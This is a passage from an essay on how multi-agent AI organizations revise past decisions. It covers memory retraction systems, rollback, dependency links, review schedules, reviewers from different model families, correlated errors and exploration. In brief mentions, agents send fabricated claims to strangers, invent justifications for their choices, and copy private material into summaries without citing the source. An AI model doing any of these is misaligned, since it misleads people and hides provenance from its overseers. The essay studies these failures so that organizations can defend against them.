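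The company would do better to rank records by source, with measurements and customers' responses above agents' own conclusions. The owner should set this order, because agents could otherwise rank their own conclusions highest. MemTX, a memory system for groups of agents, works roughly like this. It gives each source an authority weight, and when two current values conflict, the one with more authority takes precedence. If different sources have equal authority, a user decides.

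### Retraction in agent memory

Truth maintenance was hard to use even in the rule-based expert systems of its day. Paulokat (1992), in *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, contrasted its great theoretical potential with the many problems of connecting it to working programs. A language model seems to offer a way around these problems, since one can tell it that a premise no longer holds and ask it to redo its reasoning.

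*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested how well that works. In the simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority. The model picks candidate B, who has priority, and the researchers then withdraw that priority. In half the cases B also has the highest score, so B is still the right answer. The study used ten open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them picked correctly at first. After the withdrawal they were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 percent when it should stay the same. The models tended to drop the conclusion along with the withdrawn reason, even though it had other support, like record 7 in the company's table.

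Writing a short explanation before the answer raised the 46.7 percent to 74.5 percent. Across four sets of questions, telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence increased how often they kept right answers by only 3.2 percentage points. The models are small, and larger ones may do better. But following links is mechanical, and ordinary software does it without this kind of error, so there is little reason to use a model for it.

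*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Tether that divides the work this way. It is for agents that must verify software packages, datasets and similar items before publishing them. Remembering old results saves these agents from repeating checks. But a library may have passed only because a component it uses passed, and the component only because its signing key was valid. If somebody revokes the key weeks later, the notice names the key but not the library. The agent's note that the library passed was true when written but is now misleading.

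With Tether, a model that records a result also records the exact versions it rests on. Whenever an agent consults its memory, software follows these links and shows any result with a failed ancestor as unsettled. The table gives results from simulated histories in which GPT-6 Luna, with its reasoning switched off, played every role in September and October 2026:

| Memory | Failing items published, when the failure was in something they rest on | Checks per item |
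|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Past results without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Past results, all treated as unsettled after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Without links, the agents had little chance of noticing the problem. In 657 cases they relied on an outdated result when nothing they had retrieved mentioned the failure, and they published the item in 645 of those cases.

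Tether works out which results are withdrawn each time memory is read, rather than storing the withdrawals, so a result counts again as soon as all its support holds. Belief revision theorists call a similar property recovery: removing a belief and then putting it back restores everything lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes recovery as one of the most debated ideas in the field, but it would suit the bicycle-parts company well. If the count of address changes turned out to have a bug, the agents could reinstate records 3 to 6 without arguing about each one again.

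A withdrawn item may need rebuilding. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai et al., 2026) describes a system that first withdraws everything downstream of a bad source, then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, and releases only what passes tests. Six existing memory systems left 70 to 94 percent of the affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, though this follows from its design if the links between items are complete. Its low restoration rates are more informative. After corrections, it restored 45 percent of the potentially repairable items in one set of tasks and 33 percent in another. After deletions, it restored 22 and 5 percent, respectively.

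Withdrawing first keeps agents from using bad material during the repair, but the bicycle-parts company can't stop billing for a week, so it needs a status between trusted and withdrawn. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use four statuses: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. The old text stays available, so an agent can still answer questions about what the company used to do. They tested this on 100 invented cases and supplied the links themselves. Without the step that passes changes on to dependents, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference small enough to be chance. Tether's results are better evidence that links matter, at least when a failure happens several steps from the decision it affects.

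### Rolling back, and what stays done

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an organization's files, memory and settings. A rollback returns them to that saved state, and it has to restore all of them together. *MemTxn* (2026), which applies the idea to agent memory, points out that even one update can change several stored entries.

A rollback needs no record of what depends on what, so it removes even the dependents nobody knew about, but it also removes all the unrelated work done since. If the company creates ten records a day and four of them depend on format A, going back from day 180 to the first day would discard 1,800 records to get rid of 720. A rollback therefore works best within hours of a mistake. Dependency links become more valuable as good work accumulates, because they allow the company to keep it.

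Neither method can undo effects outside the organization. When agents in the AI Village sent fabricated claims to strangers, restoring the agents' files would not have removed the messages from the recipients' inboxes. A supplier that has received money may refuse to return it, and a customer who chose a bicycle because of a promised warranty has already relied on the promise. Rollback can also do new damage. If the company pays a refund at noon and then restores its memory from eleven o'clock, an agent may find the complaint still open and pay again. The company therefore has to store its list of payments and messages where a rollback won't change it. It can also use the list to find out who needs a correction.

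It is safer to hold an irreversible action until the beliefs behind it have passed some checks. In *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents write new beliefs as drafts, and the software blocks refunds, outgoing emails and similar actions while drafts are pending. If an accepted belief later proves wrong, the software revokes the beliefs derived from it and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It also marks reversible actions for reversal and logs the others as "leaked", so people can see there is damage to deal with.

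Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight other methods on five models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, GLM-4.7-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. In 24 simulated refund cases, only MemTX avoided every harmful refund with all five models. In a broader set of 90 cases, it completed between 76 and 96 percent correctly, depending on the model, and scored highest with every model except GPT-5.5, where another method did slightly better. The researchers designed the cases around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well it handles other kinds of mistake. MemTX also treats each tool as either reversible or not, although a refund that is reversible in the morning may be settled by the afternoon.

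### Links that are missing, invented or too broad

All these systems depend on good records of what rests on what, and small gaps do a lot of damage. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1 percent of the links at random, MemoRepair missed 17.7 percent of the items it should have withdrawn. At 5 percent, it missed 61.8 percent. If the only path to an item runs through n links and each is missing with probability p, the chance of missing the item is

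1 − (1 − p)^n.

With n = 19, this gives 17.4 and 62.3 percent, so the results are close to what one would expect if a typical item were 19 links from the source. A long-lived organization might well have chains that long.

An agent can most easily record the link between a decision and its grounds when it sees both together. When Tether's agents learned what an item rested on only after they had checked it, in a separate session, they published 22.1 percent of the failing items instead of 0.6 percent. Some agents also leave links out. In one group of tests, agents copied private material into a shared summary without naming its source, then acted on the summary. Every model failed all of these cases with every method, including MemTX.

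An agent that must give a justification may make one up. Suppose the first agent picked format A because its model tends to pick email addresses, but wrote "customers rarely change their address" because the form required a reason. If someone later disproves that reason, the system withdraws format A, and the agent may choose it again and give a different reason. The company could test the stated reason by removing it from the agent's context and repeating the choice several times. If the agent still picks A, the stated reason probably didn't determine the choice. Recording a prediction in advance also helps. *MEMSCOPE* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs the code behind an agent's memory. For every change, the system records a suspected cause, an expected effect and a risk, and later adds what happened.

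Software could instead log every file an agent opens. This doesn't rely on the agent's account, but an agent may open forty files and use only two. With forty links recorded for each task, the log would soon show almost everything depending on almost everything else, and one withdrawal could empty the memory. Since stated reasons tend to give too few links and reading logs too many, a company might use the logs to find possible dependents and then check them. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which flags a broad set of suspected links but withdraws a record only after a second check confirms the conflict. For example, it can withdraw a travel plan when the destination changes, but not just because a later conversation is about trains.

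Even accurate links can lead to needless withdrawals. Tether treats a result as unsettled whenever something it rests on has a newer version, even if the old version has no problem. This affected 9.6 percent of the results that were still good. Each one required an extra check, which is a reasonable burden for a package but a heavy one for a decision that takes a week to reconsider.

Some dependence leaves no link, because a coding agent that copies format A from a neighbouring script may never record a decision. Retraining makes the dependence even harder to trace. Zhao and colleagues tested repairs on ToolLLaMA-7B, a 2023 model trained to use tools. When they repaired only the stored records, the model stopped using outdated files but kept nearly all its outdated knowledge. Retraining only the model suppressed most of that knowledge, but 83 percent of its later actions still used outdated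 information because the old files remained. The company would have to repair the records and retrain the model, or restore earlier versions of both the model and the files.

Keeping the links also takes resources. MemTX used up to 14 percent more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the other methods. Whether the links are worth keeping depends on how likely the company is to need them. Suppose recording them costs $1 for each of 1,800 records, and without them an agent would have to reread every record, at $10 each, to find the ones that depend on a bad decision. Recording the links then saves money on average if the chance of needing such a search is above 10 percent.

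An organization can't withdraw what rests on a failed premise until somebody records the failure, even if its record of dependencies is complete. In the Tether experiments, users sometimes mentioned a failure while asking for something else. GPT-6 Luna left 1.7 percent of these failures out of its memory, and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B left out 22 percent.

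## Scheduled review, independent judgement and parallel alternatives

At the bicycle-parts company, nobody had a reason to count address changes during the first year. But an organization can reconsider a decision before anyone has proved it wrong. It can schedule a review, get a judgement from someone who doesn't know what the group chose, or keep an alternative running.

### Rules that expire

Some laws have a sunset clause, an expiry date after which the law lapses unless the legislature renews it. The US federal ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, so its opponents didn't have to win a vote for repeal.

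An expiry date requires a rule's supporters, rather than its opponents, to win a vote. Suppose the company's nine agents need six votes to pass any decision. Without an expiry date, a rule stays until six agents vote to drop it, so four supporters can protect it. With an expiry date, it lapses unless six agents vote to renew it. A rule with four or five supporters therefore survives only if it has no expiry date.

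The default also matters when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the company has 80 helpful rules and 20 harmful ones, and a review reaches a clear and correct verdict on half of each group. If the unclear cases stay, 10 harmful rules survive. If they lapse, all the harmful rules go, but so do 40 helpful ones. Letting them lapse is better only if a harmful rule does more than four times as much damage as losing a helpful one. Lapsing would be a bad default for the few protected rules, such as the one that requires quarterly accounts.

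Expiry dates are effective against rules that last because nobody has challenged them, but they do little when other systems depend on the rule. If the company's approval of format A lapsed after a year, the billing script would still need the format, and the agents would probably renew the approval.

### What automatic convention votes have changed

Fourteen US state constitutions require a regular vote on whether to call a convention to revise them. According to Ballotpedia's *Convention-referred constitutional amendment*, the vote is held every ten years in five states, every 16 in Michigan and every 20 in the other eight. Unlike a law with a sunset clause, which lapses unless it is renewed, the constitution stays in force whatever the voters decide.

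These votes once led to real changes. Dinan (2022), in *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions*, counted 250 state conventions since the 1770s, 25 of which came from mandatory votes. Most of the 25 were in New Hampshire, where voters had a strong reason to say yes because, until 1964, the legislature couldn't propose amendments and a convention was the only way to amend the constitution.

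More recent votes have seldom led to a convention. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 19 votes from 1965 to 1984, not all of them automatic, and at least seven led to a convention. None of the 36 votes from 1986 to 2022 did. Yes votes outnumbered no votes in two of those, Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, but the legislatures insisted on a majority of everyone who voted in the election. The last convention to come from an automatic vote met in Rhode Island in 1986. It proposed 14 amendments, and voters approved eight, according to the Brennan Center.

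Michigan voted again in November 2026, and the proposal for a constitutional convention failed (WKAR, *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions*, 2026). Unions, businesses and campaign groups had spent nearly $3 million opposing it (House, *Michigan elections*, 2026). Opponents argued that a convention would waste money and might overturn provisions voters had already approved, such as the 2022 amendment on abortion. A business group warned of "years of uncertainty and gridlock".

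A no vote doesn't show that the review failed, because voters may be content with their constitution and can usually amend it in other ways. But a convention also puts every provision at risk at once. Dinan describes voters who fear opening a "Pandora's box" and groups who fear losing the clauses they favour. Michigan voters refused a convention on the same day they overwhelmingly approved new restrictions on campaign finance. An AI organization would probably learn more by asking about one rule and one named alternative, such as whether new scripts should use format B, than by asking whether to rewrite the whole charter.

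Those who might lose from a review can prevent it. Iowans voted for a convention in 1922, but their legislature never passed the law needed to hold one, according to concon.info's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information*. Oklahoma's legislature has held no vote on calling a convention since 1970, even though voters refused in 1994 to abolish the requirement for such votes. At the bicycle-parts company, software should therefore start each review, rather than the agents whose decisions are under review.

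### Why reviews become routine approval

If two of the company's 100 rules are harmful, a reviewer that approves everything is right 98 percent of the time without examining any rules. Past approvals make the problem worse because the tenth reviewer may treat the previous nine as independent judgements, although the last eight may have followed the first.

The company could hide earlier approvals until the reviewer has decided, and require the reviewer to say what evidence would have changed the verdict. It could also include a few rules it knows are bad among those under review. If a reviewer approves those too, its other approvals are little evidence that a rule is good. This adds work, and it tests only for kinds of mistake somebody has already thought of.

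### Reviewers without the history

In the song experiment, every model's choices changed when it saw what earlier agents had recommended. A reviewer can avoid this influence by recording its own decision before it sees the group's, though the company then does the work of deciding twice. A reviewer can also check finished work without seeing how the group arrived at it.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the second approach. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for errors under four conditions:

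| What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole session that produced the work | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| The same, plus its own first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% |

A fresh reviewer that saw only the work did clearly better than one taking a second look in the original session. It also did slightly better overall than a single review in the original session, but that difference could be chance. Song reported it as significant in the first version of the paper, then withdrew the claim after checking more runs and excluding one with unreliable records. A fresh session takes little extra effort, but the reviewer still missed nearly three-quarters of the errors.

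*Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes a talk by Clement Pang, who built a system for coordinating coding agents. Pang said that reviewers who hadn't seen the discussion regularly found a third option that the original agent had never considered. This is one developer's impression. Such a reviewer may also suggest something the group has already tried, so the company could give the reviewer the history once the reviewer has recorded its own view.

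### Whether different models make different mistakes

A fresh session doesn't change the model's tendencies. In tests with questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even when it wasn't told where the answer came from. This is a good reason to have a different model do the review.

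In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reviewers from other developers checked the same 30 pieces of work. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7 percent of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

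A different model may also raise fewer false alarms as a reviewer. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers rejected 35 percent of the correct ones. It made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family, and only the other family's reviews improved accuracy significantly. The self-reviews did little harm, mainly because the model revising the answers kept the original after 83 percent of the mistaken rejections.

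In these experiments, a second model looked for faults. Asking several models to vote works much less well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about as much as

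k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. However many judges with that correlation a company adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. The "right" answer here was the one most human annotators chose, so some of these errors may be a reading that the models share and people don't.

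Results are similar on questions with clearer right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Using more accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more similar.

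*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong. But they sometimes all failed the same open-ended mathematics, programming or science question, and this happened more often than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. An organization's decisions are mostly open-ended, so multiple-choice tests may make a panel of different models look safer than it is.

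Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing families does so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two reviewers each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2 percent, while lowering both error rates to 15 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8 percent.

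The correlations come from a study of 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers used simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and shared errors from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

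Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the correct answer. The company could ask two models whether most customers keep their email address for two years, and separately whether most don't. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both models are consistently wrong, answering yes to the false statement and no to the true one, the test misses the error.

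The company should therefore investigate another model's objection, but not treat its agreement as proof. An external check, such as a count of address changes, can then resolve the question. Independent review mainly addresses cascades and an agent's attachment to its own work. It can't reveal a mistake that every available model makes, and it doesn't make the billing script easier to change.

### Keeping a second option in use

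A reviewer may find a mistake but have no alternative to replace it with. Crouch and Farrell (2002), in *Breaking the Path of Institutional Development?*, argue that institutions often escape an old path by using alternatives they already have. Their model adapts the Pólya urn. In each round, the environment draws a red or white ball from one urn, and an organization earns a reward if it matches the colour with a ball from its own. Each urn then gains another ball of the colour played from it, so the environment and the organization both become more likely to repeat colours they have already played. The organization can put a ball back and draw again, but each new draw carries a penalty.

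Suppose red comes to dominate both urns, and then the environment switches to white. At first the organization mistakes the white balls for the usual exceptions. Once it recognises the change, it needs the few white balls in its own urn, which until then had only been a nuisance.

A made-up example shows what an organization gains and loses by keeping alternatives. Suppose the first draw in each round is free and each further draw costs $10. When the winning color changes from red to white, an organization with 30 red balls and 2 white ones needs 16 draws on average to find a white ball, which costs $150. One with 24 red and 8 white needs four draws on average and pays $30. But while red was still winning, the organization with more white balls paid an average of $3.33 a round to find a red ball, compared with 67 cents for the other.

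In Crouch and Farrell's urn model, an organization may keep a mix of options without planning to, because it also works in a second environment where a different option succeeds. Dutch elites in the late nineteenth century had learned to manage conflict between religious groups, and later used the same methods in industrial disputes. Germany adapted its apprenticeships from crafts to large-scale industry and then to services. Crouch and Farrell chose these cases to illustrate the model and didn't solve it for particular values, so it is only an analogy for AI agents.

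The bicycle-parts company could use format B for its trade customers, since several buyers at one shop may share an email address. Regular use would keep the code for B working, whereas an archived copy might fail as the systems around it changed. The company would have to maintain two formats and stop agents from removing one as unnecessary, but a later switch would need less new code. The switch would be no easier for the accountant and the delivery firm, whose systems would still expect email addresses.

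### Starting again several times

The company could also make the early choices more than once. In the earlier example from Arthur's model, the better format won two times out of three. If the company ran three separate versions from the start, at least one would settle on the better format in 26 cases out of 27. Each version would need about 18 tools on average before it locked in, so the company would build about 54 tools and keep only one version's set. It would also need a way to tell which version was best.

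Cheap software makes parallel alternatives more realistic. Wroblewski describes how Shawn Wang, who runs a small team, faced a $40,000 annual bill for a software service and offered $10,000 for a replacement. Contestants spent a few hundred dollars each on building rival versions, and the team's buyers judged the finalists as they would outside suppliers.

Rerunning early choices addresses lock-in caused by chance, but not lock-in caused by a tendency all the versions share. Comparing several finished versions also guards against settling for the first workable option. In another of Crouch and Farrell's models, an organization that has to abandon its old method does this and never discovers the better replacements.

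### How much to explore

Instead of building complete rivals, the company could reserve some everyday work for methods that currently look worse. Computer scientists study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value. A standard method called UCB1, published in 2002, adds an exploration bonus to each option's average result:

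average + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the total number of tries and n is the number for that option. The bonus is large for options with few tries. Suppose the company has judged 90 warranty claims from emails and 10 from photographs:

| Method | Tries | Share judged correctly | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 90 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Photographs | 10 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.56 |

The company uses photographs for the next claim, even though emails have done better so far. If photographs stay 60 percent accurate, the company uses them for 44 claims in a row before it returns to emails, and makes about four more mistakes than it would have with emails. A simpler policy is to use photographs for a fixed 5 percent of claims. With the same 10-point difference in accuracy, this lowers overall accuracy by half a point.

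UCB1 assumes that each method's success rate stays the same, but agents may improve with practice. If they do, trying photographs on a few claims scattered over a month would underrate the method, and using them for a full week would be a fairer test. Exploration corrects a poor first impression of a method the company uses many times. It helps less with formats, because a tool that uses a different format still has to work with all the other tools. It doesn't help at all with a contract the company signs once.

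### Waiting before an irreversible choice

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined one-time choices, such as whether to develop a piece of land when nobody knows how valuable it will be in its natural state. They showed that if more information will arrive later, an irreversible choice has the added disadvantage of losing the chance to use that information, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

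Suppose a delivery firm offers the bicycle-parts company a contract that requires it to identify customers by email address for two years. There is a 60 percent chance that this suits the customers and the company gains $10,000, and a 40 percent chance that it loses $12,000. Signing now is worth $1,200 on average, so it looks like a good deal. If the company could find out within three months which case it is in, and the delay cost $1,500, waiting would be worth

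0.6 × $10,000 − $1,500 = $4,500.

Waiting is better as long as it costs less than $4,800, which is the expected loss it avoids.

If the company can learn only by trying, it gains nothing by waiting, and a short trial contract would be better. Waiting keeps options open only if agents stop adding dependents in the meantime.

### Reopening decisions too often

Constantly reconsidering every decision also causes problems. Customers can't rely on a promise that may change next week, and agents may not put work into a method they expect to lose. Frequent reviews also create more chances to overturn a good decision by mistake. If each review independently has a 5 percent chance of overturning a sound rule, the rule has an 81 percent chance of lasting through four reviews in a year, but only a 7 percent chance of lasting through 52.

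The company could require a second reviewer to confirm each reversal. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, a sound rule would have an 88 percent chance of surviving a year of weekly reviews. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, as in some of Gorbett and colleagues' pairs, the chance would fall to 36 percent. Reviewing the rule less often would protect it better than adding a second reviewer who tends to make the same errors as the first.

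The best interval also depends on the price of a review. Say a review costs R dollars, a rule has a chance λ of going wrong on any day, and a rule that has gone wrong loses L dollars a day until the next review. With T days between reviews, a fault lasts T/2 days on average, so the daily cost is about

R/T + λLT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2R/λL). With R = $200, L = $100 and λ = 1/500, the best interval is about 45 days, at a cost of $9 a day. Reviewing every week would cost $29 a day, and reviewing every 90 days would cost $11. The figures assume that a review always finds the fault and that the fault is easy to repair. If dependents pile up quickly, the company should review sooner, particularly in the first weeks after a decision, when there is still little to undo.
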